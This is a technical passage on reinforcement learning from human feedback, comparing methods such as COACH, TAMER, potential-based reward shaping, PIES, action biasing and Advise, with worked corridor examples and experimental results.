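MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on the advantage reading. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback.

The corridor shows why this can work. Let the agent step right from square 2 with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that learning can adjust. Raising θ makes a step right more likely, and for one visit to the square the expected return changes at the rate

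p(1 − p) × [Q(right) − Q(left)]

The agent tries only one action per visit, so it can't calculate this difference directly. It can, however, calculate how quickly the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with θ. This rate is 1 − p after a step right and −p after a step left. Multiplying it by the chosen action's advantage A, and averaging over how often each action occurs, gives

p × (1 − p) × A(right) + (1 − p) × (−p) × A(left) = p(1 − p) × [A(right) − A(left)]

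Both advantages subtract the same average return, which cancels, so the result equals the rate above. Each individual update may be off, but on average the updates point in the direction that increases the return. Richard Sutton and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 1999, for policies with many parameters and tasks with many states. COACH puts the human feedback f where the advantage would be:

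new θ = old θ + α × f × ∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of the action taken, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to θ. Suppose α is 1 and θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5. One "good" after a step right raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A second raises p to 0.71. If the first feedback had instead been "bad" after a step left, p would also have risen to 0.62.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This condition is hard to meet because trainers can't see the agent's action probabilities and have to estimate its policy from what it does.

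MacGlashan and colleagues thought COACH could easily be modified to learn from task reward as well. One simple way would be to add the feedback to an advantage calculated from the task reward, but the designer would have to decide how to scale one relative to the other. For example, when the corridor agent steps right from square 2 half the time, a "good" recorded as 1 is nearly eight times as large as the calculated advantage of 0.13.

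### Why fading praise harms some learners

Trainers often praise a behaviour less once the agent has learned it. Suppose an agent learns only from its owner and treats praise as reward. At square 2, it values stepping right at 1 and, because of a mistaken "good", stepping left at 0.5. The owner is now satisfied and stops commenting, so stepping right earns a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, the value of stepping right falls to 0.5 after one unpraised step and to 0.25 after two. The agent then switches to stepping left. A correct task reward would limit the damage, since the values would eventually settle at the levels set by that reward.

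Under COACH, silence is a feedback of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. Weak praise still makes the action more likely, only by less.

TAMER can ignore silence, but weak praise may mislead it. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this while training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They first gave it many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal. When they later gave a single reward for staying still, TAMER lowered its prediction for that action, and the robot drove forward.

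In the main robot demonstration, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the other two, which the trainer built up from parts. The setup favoured COACH, because the trainer was a co-author who deliberately varied the size of the feedback and gradually reduced it, as COACH allows.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. Their agent learned to reach a gold block in the game Minecraft and to patrol a room, with fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training per task. Two of the researchers again served as the trainers, and the team left tests with untrained users to future work.

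### Small samples and simple tasks

Readers could reasonably object that this evidence comes from small groups and toy problems. Eighteen people played the kitchen game, the dogs walked on small grids, and MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part in their dog study. Someone who trains a real robot for weeks may behave differently from someone paid a dollar or two to judge a cartoon dog.

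The objection applies more to some findings than others. Showing that people respond differently to the same step is enough to refute the assumption that feedback never depends on past behaviour, and the dog study found a statistically significant difference. Claims about what trainers typically do need broader evidence, and the studies disagree. Players in Sophie's Kitchen favoured rewards, participants in the first experiment by Ho and colleagues used rewards and punishments equally, and the Minecraft trainers gave mostly negative feedback at first. Designers therefore shouldn't correct for a "positive bias" without measuring it in their own trainers.

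### Delay, attention and drift

Even a trainer whose meaning is clear responds late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 further decisions by the time feedback arrived. COACH applied the feedback to the action from six decisions earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for ordinary feedback but took nearly four minutes to halve for a special +4 reward, which allowed the trainer to reward a whole sequence of actions at once. In the slower Minecraft tasks, Arumugam and colleagues found that a delay of just over a second worked.

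How much feedback people give also varies, and it depends partly on the agent. Thomaz and Breazeal found that players averaged 0.77 rewards per action and that the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected it to fall as players got used to the game. Many players explained that they gave more feedback once they saw that it helped. Arumugam and colleagues were concerned that trainers would give up if nothing seemed to change, so they kept their agent's action probabilities close together so that a few comments could visibly change what it did.

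Low standards can stop learning early. If a trainer praises a detour because it is better than the agent's earlier behaviour, COACH makes the agent take the detour more often, and the trainer must later criticise it to teach the shortest route. A trainer who is satisfied with the detour will stop giving feedback, and the agent will keep taking it.

Trainers' standards also drift, which makes old feedback hard to reuse. Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained a prosthetic arm controller with human rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. According to Zhang and colleagues, it learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent but worse ones when it wasn't. The Minecraft agent stored its trainers' comments and learned from them repeatedly, with a correction for how much more or less likely each action had since become. The correction didn't account for changes in the trainer's opinion, so a "good" given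 in the first minute because a move was better than wandering at random still counted as praise after the agent had learned something better.

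## Can feedback be added to the reward without changing which behaviour is best?

Adding a trainer's approval to the task reward can stop the agent from doing its task, even if the trainer only approves of correct actions. Suppose a trainer in the corridor adds 0.5 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. The direct route to square 5 now has a return of about 2.45, with 0.729 from the task and the rest from the trainer. An agent that steps back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever never reaches square 5 but gets about 2.63. It gets about 3.08 if it walks to square 4 and then paces between squares 4 and 3.

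The agent gains by moving back and forth because the trainer rewards each step to the right but doesn't penalise the step back. If the bonus were below about 0.27 per step, the direct route would again be best. But that threshold depends on the goal's reward, the discount factor and the layout of the corridor, and few trainers could work it out for a real task.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* while teaching an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Most people who trained virtual dogs in a study by Ho and colleagues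 created similar loops.

### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

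The added reward, F, is positive when the agent moves to a much more promising state and negative when it moves to a worse one. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the task reward is and however actions move the agent between states.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. After three steps from s₀, their discounted sum is

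[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the path ends, the designer makes that term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

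Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the sum is the same for every path and so also on average. Klassen notes that the result extends to nearly optimal policies. A policy that fell 0.01 short of the best return before shaping still falls 0.01 short afterwards.

### The corridor again

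This form requires the trainer to rate squares instead of steps. Suppose squares 1 to 4 get potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and square 5, where the attempt ends, gets 0.

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.40 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 1.5 = −1.50 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 |

On the direct route, the first three additions total 1.0935 after discounting, and the last subtracts the same amount, so the return is 0.729, as it was without the trainer. Stepping from square 1 to square 2 and back adds 0.45 and then, after discounting, subtracts 0.45, so an agent that does this forever has a return of zero.

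Leaving out deductions like the 1.5 subtracted when the agent reaches its goal can change the best policy. Suppose the program stops every attempt after six steps and doesn't set the potential of the agent's final square to zero. An agent that bumps into the left wall once, walks to square 4, steps back and returns to square 4 as time runs out keeps 0.9⁶ × 1.5, or about 0.797, which is more than the 0.729 for reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a potential of zero wherever an attempt ends, including when a time limit ends it.

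### In what sense the form is necessary

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For every added reward that doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Such a reward may still be harmless in the task at hand, but the designer can't guarantee this without assuming something more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either.

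A flat bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right does not have the potential-based form, but in the corridor it is below the threshold of 0.27, so the direct route remains best. If the reward for reaching the goal were 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.027, and the same bonus would keep the agent pacing forever. A trainer who doesn't know the task well enough to calculate the threshold can rely only on the potential-based form. Partial knowledge may not help either. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to designers who have certain kinds of information about how actions change the state.

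### Shaping as a first guess

In a note first published in 2003, Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent can get the same effect without any added reward. He compared two learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with action values of zero and receives F. The other receives only the task reward but starts every action value in state s at Φ(s). When the shaped learner takes action a, the error it corrects is

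r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's values are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ × (highest Q in s′ + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are the same number, so both learners make the same correction and their values still differ by exactly Φ afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the next step. Within a state, the difference is the same for every action, so a learner that chooses by comparing action values behaves identically under both schemes, whether it always takes the highest-valued action or sometimes explores at random.

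With a learning rate of 0.5, both learners valued a step right from square 1 at 0.225 after taking it once. An agent without shaping had to reach the goal four times before it valued that step above a step left.

Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually replaces. A good guess speeds up learning but can't improve on the best policy under the task reward. A bad guess slows learning but does no lasting damage if the agent keeps learning and exploring. This method suits feedback that guides an agent towards a goal the task reward already sets, and it is useless when the feedback is meant to define the goal. For example, no potential could make it worthwhile for the corridor agent to carry its parcel if the sensor on square 5 doesn't register the parcel. Feedback meant to correct the task reward needs a method that can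 change which policy is best.

Starting values also affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora points out that if they are too low, the time the agent needs just to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are high enough and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially.

Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential, the true value of every state, on a 25 by 25 grid. With this potential, the right action in each state has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent should recognise the right actions at once. Whether it could depended on its starting action values. When they were 1, every untried action looked better than the right one, so the agent had to test them all. When they were −1, the first poor action it tried could look like an improvement, and the agent tended to stay with it.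 Neither agent had learned the task after 100,000 steps. An agent that started at zero learned fast but took much longer to settle, and changing its starting value by 0.01 solved that.

The scale of the potential matters too. In the corridor, the first arrival from square 4 has a shaped reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This lowers the value of stepping right to −0.25, while the untried step left still has a value of zero. If the agent always takes the action with the higher value, it turns back from square 4 twice on its second attempt before it finishes. By Müller and Kudenko's conditions, the potentials here should stay below 1. Halving them all is enough to make the shaped reward for the first arrival positive.

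### Praise for actions

Trainers usually praise actions, whereas a potential normally depends only on the state. Designers can make it depend on the action too, as Φ(s, a), but the extra rewards then lower the values of different actions by different amounts. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions.

Using praise directly as such a potential doesn't work well. Suppose a trainer gives "step right" a potential of 0.5 on every square. An agent that steps right from square 2 and will step right again from square 3 receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the praise becomes a slight penalty.

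Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to find a potential that would give back the trainer's praise, R†, as the added reward:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. Rearranging gives Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), which has the same form as the equation for an action value, with the trainer's praise counted as a negative reward. The agent can therefore learn Φ alongside its ordinary action values, using the same method.

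They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner from the start. The advice was a reward of 1 for every step right or down. When they added the advice directly, the agent got worse over its 100 attempts as it discovered a loop that earned it reward. With the learned potential, it reached the goal sooner than an agent without advice.

In a second task, the agent moved a cart to keep a pole upright for at most 10,000 steps. The advice favoured pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps over the last tenth of training, first with each method's best discount factor and then with a discount factor of 0.8 for all methods.

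| Extra reward | Best discount factor | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly did little harm here because an agent that collects rewards forever also keeps the pole up. The learned potential did best in both columns and was much less sensitive to the discount factor than the other potentials. Its advice was good, however, so these results did not test whether the agent would recover from bad advice.

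### The flaw in the conversion

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the learned potential lowers each action value only by its starting potential, so if all the potentials start at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that this holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an action at a later time t, the extra rewards from then on add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time, which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

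Suppose that in the corridor the trainer's advice is worth 0.5 for each step right, the agent takes the direct route, and the potentials have settled. On square 4, the potential is −0.5 for a step right and −0.855 for a step left, because a step left lets the agent collect praise for two more steps on the way back. These actions are worth 1 and 0.81 under the task reward alone, but 1.5 and 1.665 with the extra rewards, so the agent turns back. A settled potential is the sum of the advice still to come, with the sign reversed, so this agent has the same incentive to pace as one that received the praise directly.

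Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a grid of four squares with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the original conversion never learned the shortest route, even when the researchers made them explore more. Adding the current potential back when choosing actions fixed this, but agents given good advice then learned more slowly than agents given none. The researchers attribute the slowdown to timing. As the agent collects praise, the potentials of the praised actions become more negative. The amount it adds back is therefore more negative than the potentials that went into its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

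### Advice that biases choices and fades

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its action values from the task reward only and learns Φ from the advice separately. It then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches zero. From then on, only the task reward affects the agent's choices. With the corridor values above, the agent turns back from square 4 until ξ falls below about 0.54, after which it finishes.

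On the small grid, PIES agents learned the shortest route despite the bad adviser and learned a little faster with a good one. With good advice, they also learned faster than agents without advice on the 20-by-20 grid and the cart-and-pole task.

These tests favoured PIES in one respect, because the researchers tuned how fast the advice faded for each test. On the small grid, the best setting was 5 attempts for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone with a new human trainer wouldn't know which to use, and could prolong the harm from bad advice or lose the benefit of good advice. The advice also came from fixed rules, so the experiments didn't test inconsistent trainers. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classes this kind of guarantee as recovery in the limit, because the agent follows the task reward alone only after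 the advice has gone. Before PIES, Knox and Stone had used a model of a human trainer to bias an agent's choices, and compared this with adding the model's predictions to the reward.

### Neural networks: same optimum, different result

The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent that learns with a neural network may never find that policy. Recent work describes several ways that shaping with the correct form can still fail to help or make training worse.

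When a robot makes many small movements, it can lose reward even while making progress. This happens because, with a positive potential and a discount factor below 1, an improvement has to exceed a certain size to earn anything, as Müller and Kudenko show. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the current state has a potential of 50, the agent loses reward on any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.51. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding the same constant to every potential except those of final states. In theory this can't change which policy is best, but it improved learning in their experiments, including some with neural networks. However, it can also create a large bonus or penalty for ending an attempt, so the agent may rush towards any ending or avoid them all.

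The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning corrects its values after each step, so it uses every added reward separately. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, usually judges an action by the rewards over many later steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that the potentials at the steps in between then cancel and have no effect on learning. This cancellation keeps the best policy unchanged, but it also removes much of the step-by-step guidance that shaping was meant to provide.

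*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) tested shaping on agents that see only a small part of a grid. Bonuses that left the discounted objective the same gave very different results in training. A potential based on the shortest path to the goal helped where the agent had to find an opening through lava, because it guided the agent towards the opening. On an easier grid, the agent had little room to improve because it already succeeded almost every time without shaping.

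Setting the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, as the theorem requires, increased deaths early in training, possibly because the formula can give an immediate reward for dying. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that dies ten squares away gains 10 at once, because its potential rises from −10 to 0. An agent that stays alive gets the same total from its extra rewards, but over many steps, and a network that can't yet predict those rewards may learn to favour dying. The experiments covered only two small grids, and the potential came from a full map that a trainer in a real building might not have.

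Some designers now ask a language model to supply the guidance, but the same difficulties remain. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes turning a language model's judgements into potentials and warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Its pilot ran without the shaping, so it doesn't show whether the method speeds up learning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward code that a language model writes freely, with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. If the code gives a bonus on every step, it can favour longer attempts, as in the corridor problem. Giving a bonus only once, at a milestone, prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route is best.

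Potentials that change during training need care, and a human trainer's ratings are likely to change. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that a designer can revise the potentials of states without changing the best policies, provided that each added reward uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived. Many agents with neural networks store their experiences and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that recalculating only one of the two potentials in a stored experience stops the added rewards from cancelling out. Suppose the trainer raises the rating of square 2 from 0.5 to 1, and the program uses the new rating for stored steps into square 2 but the old one for steps out of it. Going from square 1 to square 2 and back then adds 0.9 and subtracts only 0.45 after discounting, so the agent again gains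 reward by pacing. Recalculating both potentials avoids this, but each new rating then changes the values the network has to learn.

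## Does feedback work better on the reward or on the choice of action?

In the most direct comparison, a trainer's approval helped more when it influenced the agent's choice of action than when it was added to the reward. Knox and Stone made this comparison in two studies, in 2010 and 2012, on two small tasks and with few trainers. Both studies started from a model of a trainer's approval learned by their earlier system, TAMER.

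### How TAMER learns what a trainer approves of

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER as a loop. At each step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed the approval or disapproval button. If so, it compares the feedback with its model's prediction for the agent's last action and corrects the model by a fraction of the error. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, written Ĥ(s, a).

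Suppose all the predictions in the corridor start at 0 and each correction removes half the error. After one "good", recorded as 1, the prediction for stepping right from square 2 is 0.5, and after a second it is 0.75. The agent doesn't have to explore at random, because if the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another, and the agent tries the other one.

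Because trainers respond late, TAMER divides each signal among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

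Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The strongest automatic method in the comparison cleared almost none in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines after 3,000. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent. The trainer's skill doesn't have to limit the agent's, though. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with Deep TAMER, a 2018 version that uses neural networks, became better at the task than their trainers.

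### Eight ways to add the task reward

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of using already trained models of human approval to help an agent learn Mountain Car from task reward. The reward was −1 for each step until the car reached the top of the hill. The agent learned with SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning. SARSA corrects an action's value using the value of the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value among the actions available next. λ controls how far each correction spreads to earlier steps.

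Knox and Stone chose two of the 19 models that people had trained, a typical one and the best one. They ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 attempts per run. They counted a method as successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER model alone, either in total reward or in reward over the last 100 attempts.

| What the program does with Ĥ | Does its influence fade? | Result compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
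|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward | Yes | Better in total and at the end |
| Gives it to the value model as an extra input | No | Worse |
| Sets the starting action values from it | Only as the agent learns | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Adds it to the action values whenever the program uses them | No | Better in total and at the end |
| Offers "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | No | Much worse with the typical model, better with the best one |
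| Adds it to the action values only when choosing an action | Yes | Best total reward with both models |
| Lets TAMER choose the action some of the time | Yes | Second-best total reward |
| Turns it into a potential for each state | No | Little effect |

The three methods in which the model's influence faded all did well. The program multiplied the model's weight by 0.98 after each attempt, which left it with about 13% of its original influence after 100 attempts. When Knox and Stone gave SARSA(λ) alone 1,000 attempts, almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead, so it didn't simply need more time.

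Knox and Stone gave two possible explanations for the weak result of the potential, which used the highest predicted approval in each state. Human approval may indicate which action is better in a given state but little about which states are better. Or the trainers may have adapted their feedback to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states are better.

These results depended on the starting action values. SARSA(λ) alone did best when they were 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. With that start, an action's value falls as soon as the agent tries it, so the actions the trainer recommends soon have lower values than the ones the trainer would avoid. Almost all the combinations did better with starting values of about −120, because good early behaviour then raised the values of the recommended actions. The table shows the results of these pessimistic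 runs.

### Four methods on two tasks

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the Mountain Car test with the four most successful methods and added a second task, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps the pole upright. In the formulas below, β sets how much influence the model of the trainer has. β shrinks after each attempt, except in Q augmentation.

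| Method | Formula | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Partial success | No significant effect |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), for choosing and for learning | Partial success | Full success, but well behind the best two |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), for choosing only | Full success | Full success |
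| Control sharing | Take the action with the highest Ĥ with probability min(β, 1), otherwise choose as usual | Full success | Full success |

A method fully succeeded if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER model alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Reward shaping and Q augmentation did not fully succeed in Mountain Car because they beat the TAMER models only at the end. These results use the best β for each method, which someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance, so Knox and Stone also compared the methods across a range of β values. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best.

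Knox and Stone's explanation is that designers usually add feedback to the reward to guide exploration, but the reward guides exploration only indirectly. The agent has to take an action, receive the extra reward and update a value before its behaviour changes, and by then the values no longer describe the task alone. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration immediately and leave the reward unchanged. Q augmentation uses feedback both to choose actions and to update values, and its results fell between those of the other methods.

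In the corridor, adding 0.5 to the reward for every step right made pacing the best policy. If the program uses the same 0.5 for action biasing instead, all the learned values start at 0, so the bias takes the agent straight to square 5 on its first attempt. Pacing never earns the agent anything, because the learned values come from the task reward alone.

A mistake in the model does less lasting damage under action biasing, but the agent can still choose wrongly for many attempts. Suppose that on square 2 the model wrongly predicts approval of 1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping right, and that β starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per attempt. Even an agent that already knows the correct values, 0.81 for right and 0.656 for left, would choose left until β fell below 0.154, which takes 93 attempts. Under control sharing, the agent would follow its own choice some of the time from the second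 attempt on.

The ranking is clear, but the evidence for it is narrow. One of the researchers trained the only model for cart pole, both tasks used the same learning algorithm, and Knox and Stone didn't test the potential-based method on the second task. Other studies also favour guiding the choice of action. PIES, which biases choices with advice that fades, outperformed the other methods in its developers' tests. In a simplified football game, Mohan Sridharan found that action biasing improved learning. He set β by how often the trainer's model and the learned values favoured the same action. This avoids having to guess a fading schedule, but it gives the trainer the least influence where the agent most needs correcting.

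### Feedback at any time during learning

In the tests so far, the trainer had finished before the agent began learning from task reward. A trainer who can step in later needs to influence the agent in the situations they have just commented on without overriding what it has learned elsewhere, and a single β that shrinks over time can't provide this.

The 2012 method keeps a record of how recently the trainer has given lessons in each kind of situation. It describes a situation by a set of features, numbers from 0 to 1 that show how close the situation is to various reference points. Each feature f has a trace e, also between 0 and 1. During training, each trace rises by 0.2 times its feature, up to a maximum of 1. When there is no training, all the traces decay. The program then sets the trainer's influence as

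β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where c is the maximum influence. If each square of the corridor has its own feature, five visits to square 2 during training raise its trace to 1 and give the trainer full influence there. The trainer has no influence on square 4 if the agent never reached it during training. With features that overlap, a lesson on one square would also count partly on its neighbours. The method raises the trainer's influence gradually so that the trainer can see, and respond to, what the agent has already learned.

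Knox and Stone tested this with action biasing and control sharing, starting training either immediately or after 20 to 25 attempts. Even the weakest condition earned almost twice the reward of SARSA(λ) alone. Three runs per condition were too few for the differences to be statistically significant. Agents that had practised alone before training did better than agents trained from the start in three of four comparisons, and about the same in the fourth. They call this benefit of practice conclusive, but the evidence comes from the same small set of runs.

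The maximum β also shows how hard it can be to scale approval against task reward. In action biasing, β multiplies approval, and the result is added to values that depend on the size of the task's rewards, so Knox and Stone set the maximum to 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole. In control sharing, where β is a probability, they set it to 2 and 1, respectively.

### Advise: feedback as evidence

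Advise avoids this problem by converting both sources to probabilities. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. The method needs an estimate of the trainer's consistency, C, which is the probability that any one judgement is correct. It also counts Δ, the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals. With two actions and feedback on only one of them, the probability that this action is best is

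C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, two net approvals give an action a probability of 0.94, as in the earlier example of the owner who says "good" twice. If the policy learned from task reward gives the same action a probability of 0.3, Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action, which gives 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.282 for this action and 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.042 for the other. Dividing each product by their sum, so that the results add up to 1, gives the approved action a probability of 0.87.

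Advise doesn't need a schedule for fading out feedback, because the task reward can outweigh the trainer's feedback as the agent gains experience. If the learned probability of the approved action falls to 0.01, the combined probability falls to 0.14. However, the formula treats every judgement as independent evidence. A person who misunderstands a situation will probably make the same mistake each time, and ten mistaken approvals would multiply that action's odds by about a million. The agent would then choose it almost every time, even with a learned probability of 0.01.

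Using simulated feedback, Griffith and colleagues found that Advise outperformed existing methods in some scenarios and coped well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) later tested Advise with 26 people who judged an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. Their feedback led to better play than feedback from a program that knew one winning strategy. The researchers suggest this was because people did not discourage the agent from trying other ways to win.

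Two later methods apply the same idea to agents that use neural networks. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, tests Deep Policy Shaping in simulation. This method trains a network to estimate from unreliable feedback which actions are right, and on average it matched or beat the alternatives across several settings. DQN-TAMER, a 2018 method described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, trains one agent on task reward and another on human feedback, then chooses actions from a weighted average of their policies.

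### Estimating how reliable each trainer is

Advise requires the trainer's consistency as an input, but a designer rarely knows it in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it for each trainer during learning. Suppose a trainer has approved of an action eight times and disapproved twice, and the agent's experience and feedback so far give that action a 0.9 probability of being best. The next estimate of the trainer's consistency for that action is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10, or 0.74. The program repeats this calculation until the estimate settles, and averages the results over the situations the agent encounters.

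In a Pac-Man game on a 5 by 5 grid, eight simulated trainers, who were right between 20% and 90% of the time, each commented on about a fifth of the agent's actions. The estimates of how often each trainer was right converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or when every trainer was assumed to be right 80% of the time. When the researchers tested trainers one at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the program learned to reverse the first trainer's judgements.

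Reversing feedback in this way is safe only if the task reward is right. In the corridor with the parcel, the task reward favours leaving the parcel behind, and the owner disapproves whenever the agent does so. The program could therefore estimate that the owner is usually wrong and start treating disapproval as praise. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that when a trainer's estimated reliability is low, the people running the system should check both the reward function and the trainer for problems.

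Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a step after each attempt in which the program requests feedback on the actions whose quality is most uncertain. They tested this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses and four simulated trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, judged its choices. The table shows how much of the training period each simulated patient's blood glucose was in the healthy range.

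| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all. In a simulated taxi task with many good routes, choosing which questions to ask made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues also found that when a trainer's true consistency was known, using it worked better than estimating it. All the feedback came from a policy that had already learned the task, with errors added at random, so these tests show how the method performs when trainers make independent mistakes, but not when they share a misunderstanding.

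### When adding feedback to the reward helped

Adding approval to the reward sometimes helps. It improved on SARSA(λ) in Mountain Car and also helped in Harutyunyan and colleagues' cart-and-pole test.

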